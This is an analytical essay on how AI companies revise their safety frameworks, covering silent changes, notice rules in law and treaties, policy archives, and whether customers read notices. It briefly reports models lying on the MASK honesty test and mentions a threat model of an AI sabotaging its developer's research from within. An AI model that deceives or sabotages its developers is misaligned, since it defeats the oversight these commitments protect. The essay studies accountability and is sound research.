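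In the last case, a company changes its practice but leaves the text of its policy the same. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several examples from the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

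The other examples are less clear-cut. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. The same month, Google updated a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and the updated mode scored more than twice as high as the standard version on one benchmark. In its framework, Google promises to run new tests after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the earlier model's tests covered the update, and later said that Google had run additional tests.

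A notice clause that covers only changes to the text would miss all of this, because nobody edited anything. The companies could say they were interpreting their rules, and they might sometimes be right. A good notice rule therefore has to cover new interpretations and exceptions as well as new wording. Anthropic partly does this in version 3.4. It promises either to keep its practices consistent with its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. Since those reports come out every three to six months, outsiders might not learn of a departure until about half a year after it began.

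### What the companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' safety frameworks as they stood that December. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All twelve companies had written something about updating their frameworks, but in the clauses METR collected, only Anthropic promised to publish a new version before it took effect. The table gives six companies' clauses from that comparison, along with Anthropic's more recent one.

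| Company | How it says it will change its framework | Lead time it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Publishes the new text before any change takes effect and records the differences | Some, of no stated length |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect and records the differences | None |
| OpenAI | Has an internal safety group review proposed changes; reviews the framework at least once a year | None |
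| Google DeepMind | Updates the framework at least once a year; has internal governance bodies review the new version | None |
| Meta | Expects to update the framework | None |
| Microsoft | Discusses improvements every six months; publishes updates, "where appropriate", as it adopts them | None |
| xAI | Intends to publish updates | None |

Anthropic's clause used to be stronger. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, the company promised to record updates in the document before implementing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept a similar promise, and version 2.1 presumably did too, since Anthropic describes version 2.2 as an amendment to a single footnote. By version 3.4, the company promised only to publish "prior to or on its effective date", which permits publication with no lead time. Anthropic probably made this change in the February 2026 rewrite,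 because its summaries of later versions describe narrower changes. The change is material because it affects when the company has to disclose updates, but Anthropic does not mention it in the policy's changelog, so a reader who relied on that log would have missed it.

In practice, people lost little from the edit. The old clause required publication before a change took effect but didn't say how long before, so publication a minute beforehand would have satisfied it. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic dates its announcements of versions 2.2 and 3.0 to the days those versions took effect, and it issued version 3.0 while the stronger clause still applied. But because the clause wasn't entrenched, the only company of the twelve to promise any lead time could withdraw the promise by its ordinary procedure, without drawing attention to it.

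The other companies may publish more promptly than they promise. Some also have checks that partly substitute for advance notice, because somewhat independent people hear about a change while it is still a proposal. Magic, a company that builds AI for coding, requires its board to approve any increase in its danger thresholds, with input from outside security and safety advisers. Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy. The people consulted can object privately, but neither company promises to tell the public what they said.

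### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. A company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days of the change, so people may first learn of the change after it has taken effect.

Suppose a company loosens its framework on 1 June and releases a model under the looser rule on 2 June. Under SB 53, it can wait until 1 July to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. If the law required thirty days' advance notice, the company would have to announce the change on 1 June and wait until 1 July to release the model under the looser rule. SB 53 does require a company to publish a report on a new model, including summaries of its risk assessments, by the time it deploys the model. An alert reader might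 infer from that report that the rules had changed.

SB 53 has more force when a company departs from its published framework without amending it, because the law requires the company to comply with what it has published. The company can avoid a violation by amending the framework first. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers far too small to deter companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, so $1 million was less than half an hour's revenue. The penalty might still get companies to publish on time, because publishing costs them so little.

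Which document the law covers also matters. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this document is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If the legal duties apply only to the compliance document, Anthropic can rewrite its more ambitious promises without having to justify the change under SB 53.

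New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows the California law and is due to take effect in January 2027. It also requires companies to publish material modifications, but not to announce them beforehand.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has stricter requirements for what a notice contains. A company that signs it must attach a changelog to every update of its framework, with a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why. Within five business days of confirming the update, the company must also give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. It must publish a summary of the framework and its updates only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

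All three sets of rules give people a record of what changed, but none guarantees advance warning. The AI Office might see a new framework before it took effect if the company confirmed it early enough, but the code does not require that. A record is still useful because it makes it harder for a company to deny that it changed a promise, and customers who learn of the change late can still leave. Under the condition in the previous section, a record can raise the share of customers who eventually learn of a change, but it doesn't give them time to prepare or delay the company's gain.

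Congress may remove even the state-level record. In March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks. A House draft from June, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Senate negotiators wanted AI companies to have a legal duty of care and the government to have the power to block unsafe models. That might protect the public better than a thirty-day publication rule, but people outside government could find it harder to see when a company had changed its promises. The state duties stand unless Congress enacts something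 like these drafts.

### A change eight days before a launch

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

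Besides its argument about weapons, Anthropic made one about AI that automates AI research, the other danger for which it had set the standard. It argued that the main worry there was the model itself sabotaging the company's work from within, so the danger generally did not come from theft.

The timing led to an argument online. A critic complained that the company had quietly lowered its standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Another participant, who was unsure whether to agree, argued in the company's defence that companies don't understand these risks well in advance. If they did, they would have no excuse for changing the rules just before they applied. But they learn more as the moment approaches, and an unbiased company could sometimes learn that a lower standard is good enough. Under voluntary policies, each company is supposed to use its own judgement, so outsiders should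 expect some late changes even from companies acting in good faith.

The defender conceded that biased judgement would produce the same pattern, and that the difficulty of telling the two apart was a reason to want something stronger than voluntary policies. On this view, the policies are useful mainly for showing how a company is thinking at a given moment, and people have overestimated how much assurance they provide.

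The reply was that if a company changes its policy at the last minute, outsiders have no time to understand the change and comment before it matters. The person replying accepted that a reasonable company might occasionally have to do this, but thought others should hold it against the company by default, especially without a good explanation. Here the reason for the research threshold seemed doubtful, and Anthropic had not said why it made the change so late. The defender was fairly sympathetic and suggested that companies set out in advance how they will change their policies, including a period for public comment, which might help even if it were short.

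So the two largely agreed on the remedy. Companies should be able to revise their policies when they learn something late, but that doesn't explain why a revision has to take effect on the day it is published. Anthropic had issued version 2.1 only six weeks earlier, on 31 March. It could have raised its doubts about the insider rule then or, if they were new, said what had prompted them.

A thirty-day comment period starting on 14 May would have ended on 13 June, about three weeks after the actual launch. Anthropic could have delayed the model until then, met the stricter rule in the meantime, or launched on time and admitted that it was breaking its own policy. All three would have been uncomfortable, but a company that is confident in its new judgement can usually wait three weeks, and somebody might point out a mistake in that time. Waiting would be harder if a competitor was about to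 launch, which is also when outsiders have most reason to doubt the company's judgement.

### How treaties handle withdrawal

Governments face a similar problem with treaties, because they often want to be free to leave but also want warning before anyone else does. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, a country may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give all the other parties and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are.

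This clause covers lead time, content and audience in a few lines. It also lets the country that wants to leave judge whether circumstances justify leaving, much as AI companies judge for themselves whether circumstances justify a change. Other treaties require longer notice. The United States gave the six months' notice required by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001 and left in June 2002. Notice does not stop a government that is determined to leave and willing to bear the consequences.

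A notice period can create time for bargaining, though. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served the rest in 1993. A company could try the same thing by announcing a change, shelving it when customers complained, and adopting it overnight once they had lost interest. A well-drafted rule would require a new notice period for any revived proposal.

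The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is strict about withdrawal, even in emergencies. A country must give six months' notice before leaving, and if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The treaty's negotiators evidently feared that countries would want to leave just when the ban mattered most. A similar rule for safety frameworks would stop a company from loosening a safeguard while preparing to release a model that the safeguard covered. That rule would have prevented the change of May 2025, whether or not the change was justified.

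The main difference between the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a company's policy is who controls the notice rule. No member of the treaty can shorten the three-month notice period alone, because an amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all the nuclear-weapon states that are parties. An AI company could copy the three months, the statement of reasons and the list of recipients. It could also require notice of changes to the notice rule, so that cutting the period from ninety days to thirty would take ninety days' notice. But the company can still ignore the rule unless somebody outside the company has a say over it.

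## What archives of changed policies show

When a company changes a policy without saying so, outsiders can still find the change if somebody has kept the old text. Several groups keep such copies, covering the privacy policies of more than a hundred thousand websites and the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers. Researchers can compare the copies with the companies' announcements to measure how much people would miss if they relied on the announcements. An archive might also make up for weak notice rules, since the people who run it could warn others about a change even if the company did not.

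### How an archive works

A policy archive begins with a program that visits the page where a company publishes its policy and saves a dated copy. Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services, does this several times a day. Researchers who need older versions usually take them from the Wayback Machine, a public collection of saved web pages. Many copies are identical to the previous one, so the researchers strip out menus and footers and keep only the first copy of each new text.

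Researchers then compare each version of a policy with the one that followed it. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared AI companies' privacy policies sentence by sentence. They ignored sentences that appeared in both versions, then paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one still available. If the pair scored above 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, they counted it as a modification. Otherwise, they counted the old sentence as deleted. They counted any new sentences left over as additions. Two of the researchers then sorted the edits by subject and agreed on about 93% of them.

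Sorting edits takes some understanding of the policy. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI companies' safety frameworks, records that Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve in February 2026. A program would easily match the two sentences, because most of the words are the same, but it wouldn't detect that Microsoft could now hold the discussion half as often.

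Archives also miss some policies and edits. Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, collected 1,071,488 English-language privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites, spanning over two decades. They kept one copy per site for each half-year, as close as possible to the end of March or September. If a company loosened its policy in April and reversed the change in August, neither edit would show up. They obtained a policy from only about a quarter of the 5.2 million saved homepages they started with. The rest failed mostly because the homepage had no link to a policy or the Wayback Machine had no usable copy. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that their own program caused the failure for about 2% of the homepages.

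When Amos and colleagues counted updates, they left out any in which the new text was more than 95% similar to the old. That rule is sensible for keeping corrected typos out of a study of a million documents, but it would be a poor way to monitor a safety framework, because a company can delete the key number from a threshold and leave 99% of the document unchanged.

Companies also move text between documents. Tao and colleagues found that xAI moved its section on European privacy rights into a separate addendum in February 2025, and that the French developer Mistral moved details of its outside service providers to another part of its website. Someone who compared only the main policies would think the companies had deleted these passages, and would miss any later edits to them.

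A company can also change its behaviour without changing any document. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly tests models from OpenAI and DeepSeek on more than 400 social issues and records what the models refuse to write about. The researchers found evidence that the system can detect unannounced changes in company policy. This works for refusals because anyone can question a chatbot, but it would not reveal a change in a company's internal safety tests.

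### Twenty-five years of privacy policies

Privacy policies have a much longer record than safety frameworks, and companies have usually been free to change them without anyone else's agreement. In the archive that Amos and colleagues built, the largest wave of updates in a decade came in 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Policies that contained phrases associated with the new law grew by an average of 136 lines in the first half of that year, compared with 15 for the rest. The median policy also grew, from 876 words in 2009 to 1,522 in 2019. But the policies still greatly underreported tracking technologies and the outside companies involved, compared with what other researchers had measured on the websites.

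Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, examined what companies promise about future policy changes. She collected 56,416 different policy texts from 1996 to 2021 and trained a program to label their contents, using 115 policies labelled by legal experts. In 2021, 73% of policies mentioned future changes. Of these, 34% promised a notice in the policy itself, 37% a notice on the website and 22% a personal notice, such as an email, so only about 16% of all policies promised to contact users directly. Among the policies that promised some form of notice, 12% said the company would ask users to agree again, 34% gave users no choice and 54% did not specify a choice.

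These figures are approximate, because the program sometimes mislabels a passage and a company that doesn't promise an email may still send one. But they suggest that direct notice is uncommon, and a fresh choice even rarer, even in a field with decades of practice and substantial regulation.

AI companies' privacy policies have changed often. Tao and colleagues gathered 74 versions published up to August 2025 and found 3,463 sentence-level edits between consecutive versions. Most were additions, and the largest group concerned what data the company itself collects. Some edits were very small. OpenAI removed "may" from a statement in its European policy that it may aggregate users' data, which made the statement firmer, and later put the word back. Mistral first claimed to use "best practices" to filter personal data out of its training material, and later only "good practices".

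To find out what drove the edits, the researchers compared them with a timeline of 18 events. Many edits coincided with product launches, and others followed pressure from regulators, usually after a delay. OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds for using data, and of how it trained its models, about a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section for European users nearly three months after the Irish data protection authority took its sister company X to court. The researchers treat these as correlations. The timeline included only product launches and government actions, so it could not have shown whether complaints or cancellations had led a company to change its policy.

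According to Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026), online platforms often update their terms with minimal, last-minute or no direct notice to users. This preliminary study of major platforms partly aims to develop a standard way of classifying how they disclose changes. Open Terms Archive's collections include the Platform Governance Archive, which tracks 103 documents from 23 large social media services, and a newer collection of 141 documents from 48 generative AI services. Researchers can use records like these to check each change against what users were told.

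### Silent changes to safety frameworks

Zhu made that comparison for safety frameworks, using the public versions from the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven of the twelve had released at least two labelled versions. For twelve pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu traced each commitment from the older text to the newer one and added any new commitments, for a total of 710. Zhu classified each as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or to a non-binding section, or new.

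For every material change, Zhu asked whether someone who had read only the company's own account of the revision would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the company had announced the change. If the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but left out the direction or the substance, the company had partially announced it. If the account did neither, the change was silent. This gives two measures:

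strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Companies had published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. Zhu found 392 material changes in these eight.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% |
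| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| Naver (South Korea), 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% |

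The strict rate is 252 out of 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 out of 392, or 30%. Both exclude the other four pairs, all from xAI, because xAI published no account of any of its revisions. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the rates to about 71% and 43%.

A long explanation can still leave readers unaware of some changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and explained at length why the company was giving up its promise to pause. But readers would not have learned from it that Anthropic had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document. Across the eight pairs, companies that listed more separate changes tended to have lower strict rates, while the length of the account mattered less. Eight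 pairs are too few to be confident about either pattern.

Zhu also found that 230 (75%) of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, this time including xAI's, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. With those included, the share falls to a little under half of all material changes. The count also doesn't measure how much each change matters, since a new reporting duty counts the same as a lost promise to pause.

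Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies were about equally likely to leave out either kind of change altogether. When they did mention the subject of a change, they were less likely to make it clear that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger. In its changelog, for example, Microsoft described the change from six months to twelve as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Some companies were more direct. Meta wrote in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

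### A threshold that lost its number

One partially announced change affected a Google DeepMind threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, the threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, from September 2025, it covered a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

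If a model made AI progress 2.2 times as fast as in 2020–2024, DeepMind would have found it hard to deny under the old wording that the model had crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, DeepMind could say that 2.2 times was not substantial, or that the right comparison was with a period of faster progress. The loss of "can" may matter even more, because a model that was able to speed up research, but that nobody had yet used that way, could cross the old threshold but not the new one.

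DeepMind wrote in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Readers could learn from this that some thresholds had changed, but not that this one had become vaguer, so Zhu classes the change as partially announced. The change counts as silent under the strict measure but not under the lenient one.

People could disagree about how serious the edit was. Zhu's rules treat an item introduced by "e.g." as an illustration, and dropping an illustration does not always make a change material. But DeepMind also changed the period of comparison, which is part of the rule itself. The company may have decided that nobody could reliably measure a doubling in the speed of research. That would be a respectable reason, and the announcement could have given it in one sentence.

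### How far to trust the figures

The eight pairs come from only six companies, and Anthropic accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%.

A larger worry is that a Claude model made the first pass at coding the changes, and Zhu, who had designed the measure, settled the difficult cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic makes Claude, so the company's own model was used to rate how openly it and its competitors had behaved. The results do not look biased in Anthropic's favour, since its combined strict rate was 62%, close to the average.

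Silent changes were hard to distinguish from partially announced ones. After Zhu re-examined the rows that the model had coded inconsistently across repeated runs, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but their strict rates for the sample were within six percentage points of Zhu's. The strict rate therefore seems more reliable, at least as a rough estimate.

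We also don't know whether 64% is unusually high, because nobody has applied the same measure to a comparison group, such as the safety rules of chemical companies. The strict rate was no lower for revisions made after California began requiring companies to publish and justify them, but three pairs before that date and five after it are too few to show much about the law's effect.

A silent change does not prove that anyone meant to hide something. The people who write a changelog may remember a revision by its main themes and overlook the individual commitments that changed. Zhu thinks this could explain why so many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often than strengthenings. That difference fits better with research on organisations that advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen, though it could also arise because the people who write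 the announcements are proud of the new measures. Zhu does not infer intent, so a silent weakening is a reason to question the company but does not yet show that it has backslid.

### What a redline reveals

A *redline* is a marked-up comparison showing every word a company has deleted or inserted. A justification is easier to read, but the company chooses what to include and can honestly explain the general direction of a revision while leaving out many of the commitments that changed.

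*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve frameworks, praises Anthropic for publicly explaining version 3.0 of its policy and contrasts this with unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Zhu found that Anthropic did not fully announce 58 of the 86 material changes in that version. Both assessments can be right, because a company can give good reasons for its main decision without listing everything else it changed.

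Anthropic is the only company in Zhu's collection that publishes redlines. It has done so for five revisions, but not for its largest revision, version 3.0. To see what a redline adds, Zhu traced all 61 commitments through the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all of which the redline marked. Anthropic also described the revision in two pieces of prose, but there it left out one of the changes and mentioned another without giving its direction.

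A weakness of redlines is that they mark every change alike. The redline for version 3.1 marked fifteen passages, six of which had only editorial changes, such as a new date. Readers had to work out which of the others mattered, and Anthropic did not publicly state the direction of two of the five material changes. A redline of a complete rewrite like version 3.0 would have had marks on nearly every page. Zhu therefore proposes that companies list each material change and its direction, in a form that people can check against the text. For DeepMind's threshold, one line would be enough: "We removed the figure of 2x and the 2020–2024 baseline, which makes this threshold less specific."

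Ranking Digital Rights' *F2(a). Changes to terms of service*, a standard for assessing technology companies, defines a change log as a record of "the specific changes in a document". It has separate criteria for whether a company notifies users directly and how much notice it gives before a change takes effect. Many of the entries that AI companies now call changelogs probably do not meet this definition of a change log.

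Outsiders can make a redline if they have both texts, but sometimes they don't. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote to satisfy California's law, has a changelog that covers four versions. When Zhu looked for the first three, they were no longer on Anthropic's website, so nobody relying on the site could check the changelog. Companies also replaced nine framework files without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but two edits in Meta's replacement file for version 1.1 were material. In one, Meta narrowed the scope of its whole framework by deleting the words "match or", so it no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable ones.

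### Whether outsiders can supply the notice

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, comes closest to running a notice service for AI safety policies. Its Watchtower dashboard logs policy edits, including those that companies have not announced. The nonprofit also questions companies directly. In reply to one question, Google said that earlier tests covered the updated reasoning mode of Gemini 3. Gallagher recounts that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and suspects that the updated mode had been running on that model from the start. Comparing policy texts would not have raised this suspicion, because Google had not edited its policy.

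Tracking xAI's rule against deploying models that lie more than half the time on the MASK test required following both the policy's wording and the models' test scores. The Midas Project recorded how xAI broke the rule with its coding model. Gallagher adds that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just inside the limit. Zhu compared the two texts of the policy and found that in June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable. xAI published no account of the revision.

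Outsiders can also explain what an edit means. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and showed which edits lowered a company's score. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards and changed its promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to a statement that it "may" do so. DeepMind replaced the names of three councils that oversaw its framework with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public text, but they object that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening when the company gives no reasons.

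Most customers will never visit an archive, so they have to learn about its findings from other people. Open Terms Archive asks its contributors to write short memos explaining a change and its likely consequences in plain language. In one memo, Duong describes how the messaging service Telegram banned collecting data from its platform to train AI. According to its *Impact Statistics*, the project targets four groups that influence online platforms, including regulators. For safety frameworks, a journalist or a large company's software buyer could play a similar role.

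How quickly a watchdog can report a policy change depends partly on its money and staff. An archive that copies a page several times a day can detect an edit within hours, but interpreting it takes longer. Stelling and colleagues described the change to DeepMind's threshold the year it happened, and Zhu measured how well DeepMind had disclosed it about a year after the change. Language models could produce a first reading of a new framework on the day it appears, but someone would still have to check it, because people would soon stop listening to a watchdog that accused companies of weakening promises they had only reworded.

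An archive can copy only what a company has published, so it cannot provide the lead time that advance notice does, however much money or staff it has. Outsiders can tell people what has changed, often better than the company does, but only the company can warn them beforehand. If a company promised to publish every change ninety days before it took effect, an archive's dated copies would show whether it had kept its word.

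## Whether people read and act on notices

Ninety days' notice of a change gives a company's customers time to respond, but it won't deter the company unless enough of them read the notice and act on it. Researchers have measured how often people do this with software licences, privacy policies and chatbot settings, and the rates are low, though these situations differ in some ways from a notice about a safety commitment.

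### How many people read

The best evidence comes from records of what people do online. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those who opened it read a small part at most. Because the agreement was so easy to open, the researchers conclude that the effort of reading and understanding it puts people off.

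Making the terms more prominent doesn't seem to help much. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* also used browsing records of software shoppers, and found that the prominence of a licence had little effect on how many people read it. Those who read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided. This second result is more worrying for advance notice, because these shoppers bought the product after seeing the terms.

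People say they read much more than they appear to in these records. In a working paper with the same title as the later article, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) mention a survey of 147 students, 60% of whom said they skimmed or read parts of a standard contract before agreeing to it. The software shoppers were a different group, but the gap between 60% and 0.2% is too large for that alone to explain.

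The communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 college students to evaluate a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Everyone who signed up agreed to this, and only nine people mentioned the clause. In another version of the experiment, 83.4% of participants accepted terms that required them to provide a kidney or other "redundant organ". Some participants may have noticed these clauses and assumed that nobody could enforce them. Obar partly blames companies for designing sign-up screens that make it easy to click past the policies.

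All of this research is about people signing up or shopping. A short email about one change gives an existing customer much less to read, so more than 0.2% would probably read it. Companies could also keep their notices short. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that sellers be able to enforce unexpected, unfavourable terms only if they disclose them in a standard warning box, with the most important terms first. Sellers would have to leave out any term that was at least as good as consumers expected. A safety notice on this model would begin with the commitment the company was weakening most and leave out new measures the company wanted to promote.

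### What chatbot users do about their own data

Many AI companies train their models on customers' conversations, and some let customers opt out. For customers who dislike the policy, opting out is much easier than leaving because they keep the service.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 UK adults who used chatbots at least once a week in mid-2024. About 54% did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model, and only 14% knew that they could opt out. Many could have learned this from the companies' privacy policies, but Tao and colleagues found that these policies were about 54% longer than those for traditional software and required college-level reading ability.

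Tao and colleagues also cite a finding that only 7% of users had opted out of training. It comes from *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 211 UK adults who used chatbots at least once a month. Of these, 50 said they had read a chatbot's privacy policy or terms, 61 knew they could opt out of training, and 15 had done so. So no more than a quarter of those who knew about the option had used it.

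Many of the others may not have minded. When Malki and colleagues asked how concerned participants were about companies training on a user's chats, 156 answered "not at all" or "slightly". But the other 55 were more concerned, and at least 40 of them had not opted out. Over a third of participants also wrongly thought that opting out would remove what a model had already learned from their conversations.

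In the earlier hypothetical example, backsliding became unprofitable only if customers who accounted for 10% of the company's profit left. If only 7% of users change a setting to protect their own conversations, even fewer would probably cancel a useful service over a test that mainly protects strangers. The comparison is rough because the survey was small, relied on self-reports and did not measure what people did just after a notice. Some people may also care more about a catastrophe than about who reads their chats.

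### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to train its models on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, according to Wheeler's memo for Open Terms Archive, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). On 28 August 2025, the company announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would ask all consumers to choose whether to allow training. It would keep new and resumed chats for five years if they agreed, and would continue to keep chats for 30 days if they refused.

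This was a fairly good notice. Anthropic emailed users and showed them a pop-up window in the app. It postponed the change from 28 September to 8 October, according to *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, so users had 41 days to decide. After that, they had to choose a setting to continue using Claude, so almost everyone who stayed would have seen the question.

But the pop-up made one answer easier than the other. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button and, in much smaller type, a switch that allowed training and was on by default. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch agreed to training. The Decoder argued that this was probably unlawful in the EU, where a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

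Anthropic does not appear to have published how many people left the switch on. The figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because it would combine people who wanted to help train Claude with people who were trying to get back to work. The company could have learned more by setting the switch to off by default, or by presenting two equal buttons with no preset answer. A notice about a safety commitment would have a similar problem if it were a pop-up with a large "Continue" button and a small link to the list of changes, since nearly all users would receive it but few would know what it was about.

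People who disliked the change also had few better alternatives. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that six leading US companies feed users' inputs back into their models, and that some of them do not let consumers opt out. Someone who left Anthropic over the change could easily have ended up with less control over their data.

### Whether a few readers are enough

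Economists and legal scholars have long argued that most customers don't need to read contracts, because a few careful readers can protect everyone else. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made the best-known version of this *informed-minority* argument in 1979. Suppose some buyers compare terms and refuse to buy from sellers whose terms are bad. A seller that can't tell these buyers from the others has to offer good terms to everyone or lose the careful buyers. If there are enough careful buyers, it will offer good terms, and the buyers who never read anything will benefit.

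The argument has influenced courts as well as scholars. In a 1996 case about a software licence, the American judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that competition among vendors protects consumers, and that judges should not try to do so by revising what is in the package.

Schwartz and Wilde gave an example in which a third of buyers had to be informed for the market to reach a competitive price. The share depends on costs, but it would usually have to be far above the 0.2% of shoppers who read software licences. In their working paper, Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost software sellers to promise maintenance and support, a term that buyers would like. They found that a seller would do better to lose every buyer who read the licence than to offer that term. This would probably still be true if 10 to 100 times as many shoppers read it, or roughly 2% to 20%.

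Similarly, in the earlier invented example, if the 0.2% who read the terms accounted for 0.2% of the profit and all left, the company would lose $200,000 a year and gain $10 million.

However, those figures may understate how much of an AI company's business comes from informed customers. The software study covered retail shoppers, while a large business customer may have lawyers who read every notice. If five such businesses account for 10% of the profit, it could be enough for those five to read the notices carefully.

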